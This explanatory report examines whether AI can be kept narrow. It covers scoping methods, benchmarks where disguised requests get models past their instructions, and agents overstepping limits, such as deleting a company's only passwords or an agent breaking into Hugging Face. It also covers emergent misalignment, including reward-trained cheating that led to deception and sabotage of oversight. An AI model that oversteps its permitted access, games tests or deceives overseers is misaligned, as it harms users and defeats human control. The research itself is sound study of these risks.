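- for permitted requests, (distance between the old and new activity)²
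- for other requests, cos(old activity, new activity), or zero if the cosine is negative

The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training therefore leaves the way the model handles permitted requests almost unchanged, but disrupts the way it handles other requests so that it can't answer them sensibly. This is similar to the scrambling used in unlearning, which tends to leave the knowledge in the weights.

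In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared these methods at IBM on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, a model had to accept several kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and judging the tone of reviews, and refuse everything else. The table shows how often it refused each kind of request.

| Method | Permitted requests | Unwanted kinds used in training | Unwanted kinds not used in training |
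|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse the kinds of request in its training examples. It worked less well than instructions alone on unfamiliar kinds, although the results varied a lot between tasks. In other tests, Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best when the training examples covered many kinds of unwanted request. A developer who relies on fine-tuning therefore has to anticipate what users will ask, which is hard for the same reason as proving that a model can do only one thing.

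Circuit breakers also held up better against deliberate attacks. The researchers found that circuit breakers changed the model's activity throughout a request, while fine-tuning changed it only towards the end, and suggest that this explains the difference. But circuit breakers were difficult to set up, and small changes in the settings could ruin the result. The researchers recommend fine-tuning or a probe unless the developer has few kinds of example to train on.

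### How well instructions work

Most developers start by giving the model instructions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well larger models follow them. The researchers wrote instructions for 21 roles, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper. Each set listed what the model should answer and refuse, with examples of both, and included a standard reply for off-topic requests and rules for resisting manipulation.

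The researchers then asked 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects. They also had another model rewrite each question so that it looked like part of the job but still asked for the same information. Finally, they put 50 genuine questions to each role, because a model that refused everything would be perfectly confined and useless. The overall score combines the results:

score = 2 × A × R ÷ (A + R)

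Here A is the percentage of genuine questions that the model accepted, and R is the average of its two refusal rates. GPT-5 refused 98.4% of the plain off-topic questions and 63.4% of the disguised ones, so R is 80.9. With A at 99.1, its score is 89.0. The table gives the English results for some of the models.

| Model | Genuine questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused | Score |
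|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

The best models did well, though Claude Opus 4.1 answered about one in 20 disguised questions. The open-weight models did much worse. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

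Neither greater size nor reasoning reliably made models refuse more disguised questions. Qwen-3's 8-billion-parameter model refused more of them than the 235-billion-parameter version. When the 30-billion-parameter version reasoned before it answered, its refusal rate rose from 24% to 93%, but the 32-billion-parameter version's fell from 17% to 4%. Answering one disguised question also made a model more likely to answer others. In the human resources role, Mistral's model refused 93% of disguised questions at first, but only 29% after it had answered one.

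Lei and colleagues tried two remedies, each adding a sentence or two after the user's message. One reminds the model to go back to its instructions, and the other has it restate the request in its shortest form before responding. The reminder raised Llama-3.3's score from 53.9 to 95.0, and restating the request raised it to 77.3. GPT-5 gained about three points from either remedy. But both lowered the score of Google's Gemma-3 (27B). With the reminder, it accepted 37% of genuine questions, down from 74%. A company would have to test these remedies on its own model before relying on them.

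The questions in this test were harmless, and a bank loses little if its chatbot answers one about geography. The researchers argue that a model that can't refuse obvious off-topic questions may also drop more important safeguards. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show it, because developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests and have little reason to train them to withhold trivia. The results do show that disguising a request could often get a model to use abilities that its instructions had placed off limits.

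### Agents that leave their permitted area

An agent can go beyond its job through its actions as well as its answers. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, tested eight models on checking the security of simulated websites while staying within a permitted area. In each of the 30 tasks, the agent had to look for a hidden code that it could reach only by leaving that area. In one task, it had to check whether an ordinary helpdesk user could read a restricted ticket, without changing any ticket's owner. The only way to read the ticket was to change its owner, so an agent that followed the rules had to give up.

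Each model attempted every task three times without limits, to measure its capability, and six times with limits. If an agent submitted the code in a limited run, that proved it had broken the rules. An agent could also break them without finding or submitting the code, so the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the remaining records. Across 1,440 limited runs, the submitted codes proved 227 violations, and Claude Sonnet 5 reported 331 more.

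An expert checked 100 of the judge's decisions, agreed with 36 of the 50 violations it had reported, and found no violations among the other 50. The first estimates are therefore probably too high. The last column of the table is based on the researchers' correction for this.

| Model | Reached the goal with no limits | Estimated violations with limits | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 30.0% | 22.6% |
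| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 57.2% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.0% | 39.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 39.4% | 33.1% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 24.4% | 16.5% |

The clearest contrast is between two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus was more capable but broke the rules less than half as often. Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.2 were equally capable, and the difference between their violation rates is small enough to be due to chance. The two weakest models may look safer partly because they seldom got far enough in a task to choose whether to break the rules. Caldwell and colleagues call the results for individual models provisional because all 30 tasks concern web security and the agents may have realised they were being tested.

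### Why similar models behave differently

*ScopeBench* doesn't identify what caused the differences. All the models did the same tasks in the same software, so the gap between Opus and Sonnet probably comes from how Anthropic trained them.

Training can reward persistence at the expense of restraint. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other goals. A model that has learned to push through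 obstacles may treat rules the same way. This could explain some of the differences in *ScopeBench*, but nobody has tested it on those models.

Failure to understand the rules is a less convincing explanation, because in 46 of the *ScopeBench* runs the agent obtained the code by a forbidden route and then didn't submit it. The researchers often saw agents recognise that they had gone too far and start looking for a permitted route. Similarly, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, depending on the model, and that some later judged their own conduct unethical.

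Stating the limits more formally didn't help much either. Caldwell's team wrote each limit once as a casual message and once as a formal document, and the overall violation rates differed by 0.4 percentage points.

The *ScopeBench* tasks put unusually strong pressure on agents to break the rules, because the agents could not succeed otherwise. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless jobs that they could finish without overstepping. One was to tidy a folder containing rubbish and the only copy of a company's passwords. Three of the four agents they tested deleted the passwords.

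In this study, Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs when the prompt spelled out what it could do, and in 17.1% of matching runs when the prompt didn't. The software around the model mattered even more than the prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of overstepping ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, had the lowest rates.

A clear limit can work well if the agent can do its job without crossing it. When the job is impossible within the limit, as it may have been for OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face, the company also needs controls that don't depend on the agent staying within the limit, such as blocking its access to other systems.

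### Training on one bad habit

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour outside the job. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an example they called emergent misalignment, in a paper that *Nature* later published. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

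Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked the models 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

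As a control, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct answers in the same fields, and it did not become misaligned, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the choice of subject was the cause. They also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It scored 7% before fine-tuning, because of a few specific problems such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had the same kind of effect.

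The rate of misalignment varies greatly with the model and the data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. But *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six small models on bad advice mixed with ordinary conversations, and only one became noticeably misaligned, at 18%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven from question to question.

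### Where the misalignment comes from

Wang's team looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate patterns. They searched for patterns that had become stronger after the bad fine-tuning. The most influential one was usually active on text that quoted morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed the misalignment.

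They propose that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain would give bad advice, so strengthening that character helps the model match the faulty examples but also brings out the character's other habits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern made as many as 62% of a model's answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

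Another explanation is that making a model behave badly in general takes a smaller change to its weights than making it behave badly in only one area. The two explanations are compatible, since an existing villain character could make the general change small. If the character explanation is right, the problem depends on broad training data that includes descriptions of villains, which a model trained only on protein sequences lacks.

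### Preventing it

Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to reverse once a developer has noticed it. Wang's team took a model that had learned to write insecure code and retrained it on fewer than 200 correct examples, and its misalignment score fell almost to zero. Correct health advice worked nearly as well as secure code. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so a developer could remove the malicious answers and be left with a model that writes insecure code.

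*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways to prevent the problem during fine-tuning. One penalises the model for moving away from its original outputs. This worked, but it made harmless tasks harder to learn when they differed from what the model already did. Two others push the model towards bad behaviour during training, either by instruction or by changing its internal activity, so that training shifts its weights less in that direction. The instruction worked better on a model with 32 billion parameters than on one with 7 billion. Changing the internal activity could prevent the model from learning when the developer trained it with rewards.

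The best results came from mixing in carefully chosen good examples. To choose them, the researchers compared the loss of an aligned model with the average loss of several misaligned ones:

score of an example = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) ÷ (aligned loss + a small constant)

Suppose the aligned model's loss on a good answer is 2.0 and the misaligned models' average is 3.0. Ignoring the constant, the example scores 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give the answer, so training on it counteracts misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues found that including high-scoring examples in training prevented most of the misalignment and still let the model learn its new task, but they don't consider any of the methods perfect.

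### What this means for tailored models

Fine-tuning a general model for one job may change how it behaves elsewhere, and tests confined to that job could miss the change. A hospital might check a model's medical answers carefully but never test what it would do if given power. Looking inside the model could help detect such changes. Wang's team found that the villain pattern had already strengthened when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which their test questions found no misalignment.

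The researchers made the training data in these experiments faulty on purpose, so the results don't show that ordinary tailoring is dangerous. Misaligned answers began to appear when about 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or about 75% of the code was insecure. A careful company should be able to keep errors well below those levels. Ordinary text written by people caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned.

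A more realistic worry is that a developer will accidentally reward a model for the wrong behavior. When Wang's team trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. A developer who rewards a coding model for passing tests could unknowingly teach it to cheat, even if every example in the training data is correct.

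## Would a world of narrow systems stay narrow?

Even if developers built only narrow systems and each one did only its own job, connecting them could produce a general system, because a group can have abilities that none of its members has. Competition could also reward systems that act without waiting for a person. Researchers were already arguing about this in 2012, though they spoke more of tools and agents than of narrow and general systems.

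### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a powerful AI agent with goals friendly to people. In the part of his critique reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the group of neglecting a safer design.

His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to get the driver to go anywhere. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions:

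- Tool: calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given the data D. Then explain A and its likely effects to the user.
- Agent: calculate which action A would maximise P, given D. Then carry out A.

Karnofsky's tool AI differs from an agent only in the last step, when the agent acts. He thought programmers could usually leave that step out, even in a system with general intelligence. His tool AI is therefore limited in autonomy but not in breadth, like Aguirre's oracle.

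Karnofsky answered two objections that still matter. The first was that a tool might need to collect more data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that the tool could propose what to collect and let people decide, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. The second was that some people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought security measures were needed to stop them, which is close to what today's campaigners want from governments.

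Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that much of the difficulty lay in getting the program to "explain" its reasoning. An advanced planner's full reasoning would be too long for anyone to read, so the program would have to choose what to show by predicting how it would affect the user's beliefs. Such a program could manipulate people. Its advice might also be impossible to check. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm the claim by reading the sequence. Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for approval. Cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders without asking, because asking would be more trouble than it was worth.

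The protein example applies to narrow models as much as to general ones. But a biologist can test a protein in the laboratory before anyone gives it to a patient. People can therefore use a tool safely without understanding its reasoning, provided they can test its advice before doing anything irreversible.

Later events partly supported each side. Language models acquired broad knowledge and reasoning while doing little except answering questions, as Karnofsky had thought possible. Within a few years, though, developers were adding software that acts on the models' answers, which in Karnofsky's terms changed the last step.

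### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools even if tools worked well. Part of his case is that agents are better at acting, because a tool's advice has no effect until someone reads it, decides what to do and does it. At a trading firm that worked this way, prices would move before anyone had finished reading the advice.

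He also argued that agents learn better because they can choose their own data and computation. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works, and knows that every higher dose works too. If she has to choose all the tests in advance, she needs to try nearly every dose. A program that chooses each dose after seeing the last result can start in the middle and rule out about half the remaining doses with each test. It needs only 10 tests, because 2^10 is 1,024.

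Choosing where to spend computation helps in a similar way. In the olympiad tests, Gemini solved more problems by correcting one proof up to 20 times than by writing 128 separate proofs.

Branwen's argument is more persuasive about autonomy than about breadth. The dose-finding program chooses its own data but is still extremely narrow, and a self-driving car acts alone without being general. However, the specialised prover Goedel did worse when it had to correct its proofs, apparently because it lacked general skills. If feedback is hard to interpret, a system may need breadth to benefit from autonomy, so competition that favours autonomy could indirectly favour breadth too.

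### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different route to general ability. He expected developers to build many AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. Together, these services could eventually do anything people wanted from an AGI, including developing new services. The collection as a whole would be generally intelligent, without any single agent needing to be.

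One of Drexler's examples is a translation service. It might need knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job ends once it has translated the text. His services therefore perform narrow tasks but can have broad knowledge. A government that allowed only models with narrow knowledge would rule out some of these services.

Drexler gave several reasons to think this arrangement would be safer than a single agent. Engineers could test each part separately and reuse the ones that worked. They could also limit the information each part received and have independently built systems criticise one another's proposals. He doubted that competition would force people to hand over their most important decisions to AI systems. Quick reactions are valuable in a battle or a fast market, but strategic decisions are usually slower and have higher stakes, and people can assess an AI system's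 advice before acting on it.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a reply to Drexler, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weaker ones would be hard to combine into a system that could compete with a unified agent. He thought many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He also argued that many services would need the same underlying skills, so it would be more efficient to put those skills in one system that could pick up new tasks quickly.

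Ngo also expected the pressure for efficiency to reach strategic decisions. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice. It might then combine its narrow systems and give the whole an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

The two disagreed more about which design would prevail than about the risks. Drexler wrote that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also thought that advanced services would make AGI easier to build, and that someone would probably build it unless others prevented them.

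Developments so far support Ngo's argument about efficiency. A single language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions without developers having to build a separate service for each. Drexler accepted four years later that language models had weakened his argument that a unified system would be more complex to build, but he still considered powerful unified agents riskier.

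### Four systems in a laboratory

Connecting specialised systems can produce general abilities. Suppose a company wants an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic at room temperature. It connects four AI systems, each with a limited job.

| System | What it does | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Chooses the next question and divides it into tasks | Look up facts or test an idea |
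| Literature-search model | Finds and summarises relevant papers | Find out anything that nobody has published |
| Coding model | Writes and runs software to analyse data | Obtain new measurements |
| Laboratory-control model | Operates robots and instruments | Decide which experiment is worth doing |

The planner first queries the search model for enzymes known to break down similar plastics. It then has the coding model write a program that ranks possible changes to those enzymes. The laboratory-control model makes and tests the 10 most promising versions, and the results go back to the planner. If heat destroys the best enzyme, the planner queries the search model for papers on making enzymes more stable, and the cycle starts again.

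The combined system can pursue a goal over many steps and change its plan when an experiment fails. It also learns, in the sense that each cycle starts with a longer record of results, even though no model's weights change. It can discover facts that are missing from the literature. The system can even extend its own abilities, since the coding model can write a program to read an instrument's data if the format is unfamiliar.

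How broad the system is depends largely on its planner. If the planner can only pick enzyme variants from a list, the system can only improve enzymes. If it accepts any goal in ordinary language, someone could ask for a better battery or a new poison, and the same system would start work on it. Such a planner would probably be a general language model, and several theorem-proving systems already use a general model as their planner. This fits Ngo's warning that the part coordinating the others would need a broad understanding of the world and might be the most dangerous.

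The coding model also adds breadth, because it can write software to replace a missing part. The loop still couldn't negotiate a contract or run a factory, but someone could add those abilities by connecting more systems, without retraining any of the original four.

### What human approval would cost

The company could require a person to approve each new kind of task. This would take little time, because the kind of task would rarely change, and it could keep the loop working on enzymes. But the software would have to recognise when a task was new, and disguised requests often got past similar limits in the tests of scoped chatbots.

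It could also require approval before every experiment. This would bring the loop closer to being a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because the system would propose each action and a person would decide whether to take it. The cost depends on how fast the loop runs. If one cycle takes t minutes, a review takes r minutes and reviewers work h hours a day, then

slowdown = (24 ÷ h) × (1 + r ÷ t)

Suppose a cycle takes an hour, a review takes 10 minutes and a reviewer is available for eight hours a day. The slowdown is 3 × (1 + 10/60), or 3.5, so the loop completes about seven cycles a day instead of 24. If the work involves only software and a cycle takes six minutes, the slowdown is 8, and the loop completes 30 cycles a day instead of 240. Having reviewers work in shifts would remove the factor of 3, but the 10-minute review would still take longer than the six-minute cycle. As AI systems get faster,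 requiring human approval slows the loop by a larger factor.

The company could instead approve a range of experiments in advance. A biologist could list the permitted chemicals, quantities and temperatures, and a simple program could block anything else. The planner could then respond to each result without waiting for approval, so the company would keep most of the speed and most of the benefit that Branwen described. This works for enzymes because the limits are easy to write down. Listing every acceptable action would be much harder for a system that sends emails or buys supplies.

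Approval also protects people only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to refuse. Karnofsky expected people to remove reviews gradually as they came to trust a system, and each removal could be reasonable. After enough removals, the company would have an agent that nobody had decided to build.

### General ability from groups of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) apply this reasoning to networks of agents. They propose that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is AGI by itself. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results. The example shows how skills can combine, but it is weak evidence that they would add up to AGI, because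 a good general agent might well do the whole job alone today.

Tomašev and colleagues' economic argument is stronger. A leading general model is too expensive for many routine tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. This creates demand for specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. Common standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, give agents a shared way to use tools and communicate. They think the spread of these standards could matter as much as improvements in the agents. They are writing about a future network, and don't claim that a patchwork AGI already exists.

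A limit on general models would probably give companies more reason to build networks of narrow systems. Today, a company that wants general ability can buy access to a general model. If the law took that option away, connecting narrow systems would be the obvious substitute, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to treat the result as one system.

Testing each part separately wouldn't reveal what the network could do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that every agent could pass its own audit while the group had general abilities that no audit had measured. Testing every possible group would soon become impractical as the number of agents grew. n agents can form 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 1,013 for ten. The agents in each group could also be connected in several ways.

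The connections between systems can affect how they behave as a group. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which agents take on different roles once communication between them becomes good enough. In this model, an operator can trigger coordination across the whole group by improving how messages travel, without changing any agent. The result is theoretical, and real networks may not change so suddenly.

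Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. To limit the danger, they propose keeping markets of agents separate from the open internet and important infrastructure, and having people check outputs before they affect the outside world.

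They also point out that people could become part of the patchwork. A group of agents might hire a technician to carry out one experiment while still setting the goals themselves. The technician would supply a missing skill but have no more control over the project than a laboratory robot would.

### What experiments with groups have found

The available experiments partly support the critics who expected a unified agent to be more efficient. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with groups organised in four ways, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers tested 260 combinations and gave both the same amount of computation. Groups without a central coordinator did 9.2% better than single agents at searching the web, where agents can explore different leads at once. But every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse at planning tasks in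 a game, because each step depended on earlier ones and the agents used much of their computation on coordination.

*PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons from several studies between groups of agents and single agents that could make repeated attempts or had the same computing budget. Groups scored slightly lower on average, by 0.042 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the studies, a group and a single agent had the same total number of tokens for reasoning. The group scored 0.077 higher when that total was 100, which cut the single agent's reasoning short, but the single agent scored higher with 500 tokens or more. The group's advantage therefore seems to have depended on the single agent having too few tokens to finish reasoning.

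These results don't show that a network of narrow systems would be weak, because the experiments used language models that were already general, and dividing the work among them added few new skills. In the laboratory example, no part could do the whole job alone, so the parts would have to be connected to have any chance of success. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that groups make the most sense when their members differ, for instance in their expertise, sensors or permissions. It also warns that one model's error can spread through the group, and that it can be hard to tell which part made an important choice.

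A more useful experiment would connect demonstrably narrow models and test the group on subjects its designers hadn't planned for, which none of these studies did. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents can find ways to communicate and divide up work without anyone connecting them, but those agents ran on general models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how coordinated groups might reach superintelligence through parallel work and specialisation, but it assumes that each member is already AGI. The argument that narrow systems can together produce general ability therefore still rests mainly on reasoning and examples.

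### Tegmark's definition of tool AI

Tegmark has an answer to the claim that tools will turn into agents, because his definition of tool AI requires that people can control it. If connecting four safe tools produces something that nobody can control, the result isn't tool AI, and he wouldn't allow it on the market. So a company couldn't defend a dangerous system by showing that each part was safe.

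But the definition doesn't show that useful combinations can meet the standard, or that people will choose the ones that do. Branwen predicts what companies will build under competition, and a definition can't refute that prediction. A binding rule could change what they build by removing uncontrolled systems from the market, just as safety rules stop airlines from saving money by buying engines that failed their tests. Tegmark's answer therefore depends on someone enforcing the standard, and on developers being able to show they have met it.

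Showing this for a combined system would be difficult. Suppose each of the four laboratory systems has a 1% chance of a serious error in each cycle, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99^4, or about 4%, in a single cycle and 1 − 0.99^96, or about 62%, over 24 cycles. The combined system could also cause harm without any errors, if each part correctly carried out its share of a harmful plan.

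The makers of the four systems could not calculate that risk in advance, because they wouldn't know what a customer would connect to their products. If Tegmark's standard covered only what developers sell, it would miss a loop that a customer assembled from approved parts. To cover the loop, the standard would also have to require the customer to demonstrate control, and the customer may be a small laboratory with no experience of testing AI.

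## Why do advocates want binding rules on the models themselves?

Tegmark's standard for tool AI would work only if someone enforced it, and advocates of narrow AI want governments to do so. They argue that developers won't voluntarily hold back from building powerful general systems. They also argue that the law must apply to the models themselves, because rules about how people use AI would come too late or miss too much. Someone could accept either claim without the other. For example, a person who distrusts companies' promises might still prefer strict rules for AI in hospitals and banks to any rule on how developers train models.

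### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies each choose between building narrow systems and building a general one. The table shows how well each combination turns out for them, with the first company's result listed first.

| | Second company stays narrow | Second company builds a general system |
|---|---|---|
| First company stays narrow | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First company builds a general system | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

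The first company gains 1 by building a general system, whatever the second does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second stays narrow, and 1 instead of 0 if the second also builds one. The second company faces the same choice, so both build general systems and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stayed narrow. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI developers.

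A promise to stay narrow doesn't help, because breaking it still gains 1. A penalty can help. If a regulator detects a violation with probability p and imposes a penalty F, building a general system costs p × F on average, so the choice changes only if

p × F > 1

If the chance of detection were one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 4, the full value of winning to the company. A law with large fines but poor inspection might therefore not change the company's behavior.

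In the table, a company always does better by building, but the numbers leave out the harm a disaster would do to the company itself. Suppose a disaster would lower each company's payoff by 20, and the risk of one is 10% if one company builds a general system and 12% if both do. Each company's average loss is then 2 if one builds and 2.4 if both do, whether or not it built a system itself.

| | Second company stays narrow | Second company builds a general system |
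|---|---|---|
| First company stays narrow | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| First company builds a general system | 2, −2 | −1.4, −1.4 |

A company now does best to stay narrow if its rival does, since 3 is better than 2. But if the rival builds, the company does best to build too, because the rival has already created most of the risk. With these numbers, a company should stay narrow if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that its rival will. Inspectors who could confirm what each company was building might give both enough confidence to stay narrow, even without a penalty.

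The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a fuller model of such a race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model includes the harm from losing control, which can exceed the value of winning. Depending on the numbers used, both sides pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the other side tries to catch up. In a fourth case, which the researchers call "Trust", both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will take advantage.

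Real companies also choose again with each new model. Suppose the two companies in the first table agree to stay narrow, and both will build general systems for ever if either breaks the agreement. Breaking it gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. If a company values each round at δ times the one before, it will keep the agreement when

2δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/3

Two companies that care moderately about the future could restrain each other without a government if each could see what the other was doing. That restraint fails if a single round of competition can give the winner a lead that nobody can close. Many developers fear that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could create such a lead.

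### Voluntary restraint in 2026

Companies had made promises of this kind before 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

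In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended such commitments as first drafts. He thought premature regulation could be badly designed, and that companies would learn faster by trying out rough policies and revising them. But the freedom to revise their own policies also lets companies weaken them.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause, blaming a collective action problem in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing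 development*.

This is good evidence that competition weakens promises, though Anthropic was preparing for a situation that it expected but said had not yet arisen. The new policy still commits it to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence of a significant lead and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay as needed if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. In being willing to hold back if its rivals do, Anthropic is behaving more like a player in the second table than in the first.

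In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They said that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories know their industry well, but they also have a motive to believe this, since it excuses them for continuing the work. They did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they disagree among themselves.

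OpenAI did slow down alone, which no company in the first table would do. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) and work on its next model, Astra. It later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But both decisions followed a specific failure, and a company can expect to lose customers and face lawsuits if it sells a model that ignores its users' limits, so self-interest may explain them as well as fear of catastrophe does.

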